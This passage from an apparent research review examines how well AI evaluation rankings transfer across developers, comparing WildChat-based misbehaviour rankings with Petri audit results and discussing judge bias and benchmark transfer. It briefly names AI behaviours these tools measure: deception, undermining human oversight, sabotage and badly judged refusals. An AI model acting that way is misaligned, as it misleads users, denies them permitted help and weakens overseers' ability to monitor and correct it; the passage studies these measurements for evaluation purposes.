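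They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. For the eleven models with results from both methods, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that also governs how models act in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would provide little evidence about serious misbehaviour. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for deception or sabotage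 alone would help to decide.

Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. The two methods showed similar trends over time, so if newer models generally do better on both, the rankings would largely agree even if the methods measured different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would test this, as would checking how well release date alone reproduces the ranking.

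Sheahan and Carroll also warn that the judge, GPT-5.4, may favour other OpenAI models because they follow similar policies. When they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, since there is no obvious reason why Anthropic's audit tool would favour OpenAI's models.

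Even a perfect match would show only that the two proxies agree with each other, and both may rank models differently from real use. Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat results with real use only for OpenAI's models, where the rankings within each category of misbehaviour agreed only moderately. Overall rankings may be easier to predict than rankings for a single kind of misbehaviour.

### Rankings, levels and efficiency

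Rankings carry over to other developers when the models differ widely, but not reliably when they are close. In Amin's data, the model with the higher coding score also had the higher GPQA score in 89% of pairs from the same developer and 76% of pairs from different developers. Among the 15 models that scored above 76% on SWE-bench, this was true of only 48% of pairs from different developers, no better than guessing. These figures cover ten developers, five of them with a single model. The only evidence on misbehaviour is one comparison of 11 models from at most four developers.

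Levels carry over less well. Amin's forecasts of GPQA scores missed by 6.5 to 12.4 points at the four developers tested, too much to separate most leading models. Smola's results cover four to 15 families in each collection, and some families were much harder to predict than others. Sheahan and Carroll's evidence on rates of misbehaviour in real use comes only from OpenAI. An evaluator who applied the relation found for OpenAI to another company would assume that the two companies' users ask for similar things, and would first have to define misbehaviour the same way for both.

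The efficiency with which compute produces capability does not carry over between model families. Ruan and colleagues found different relations between compute and capability across 21 families, and Maia Polo and colleagues usually needed at least one model from a family to estimate that family's efficiency. The effect of adding parameters and data seems similar enough across their 30 families to predict a family's larger models from that known model. The known model should come from the same generation as the predicted one, because a developer's efficiency can change when it adopts new data or training methods.
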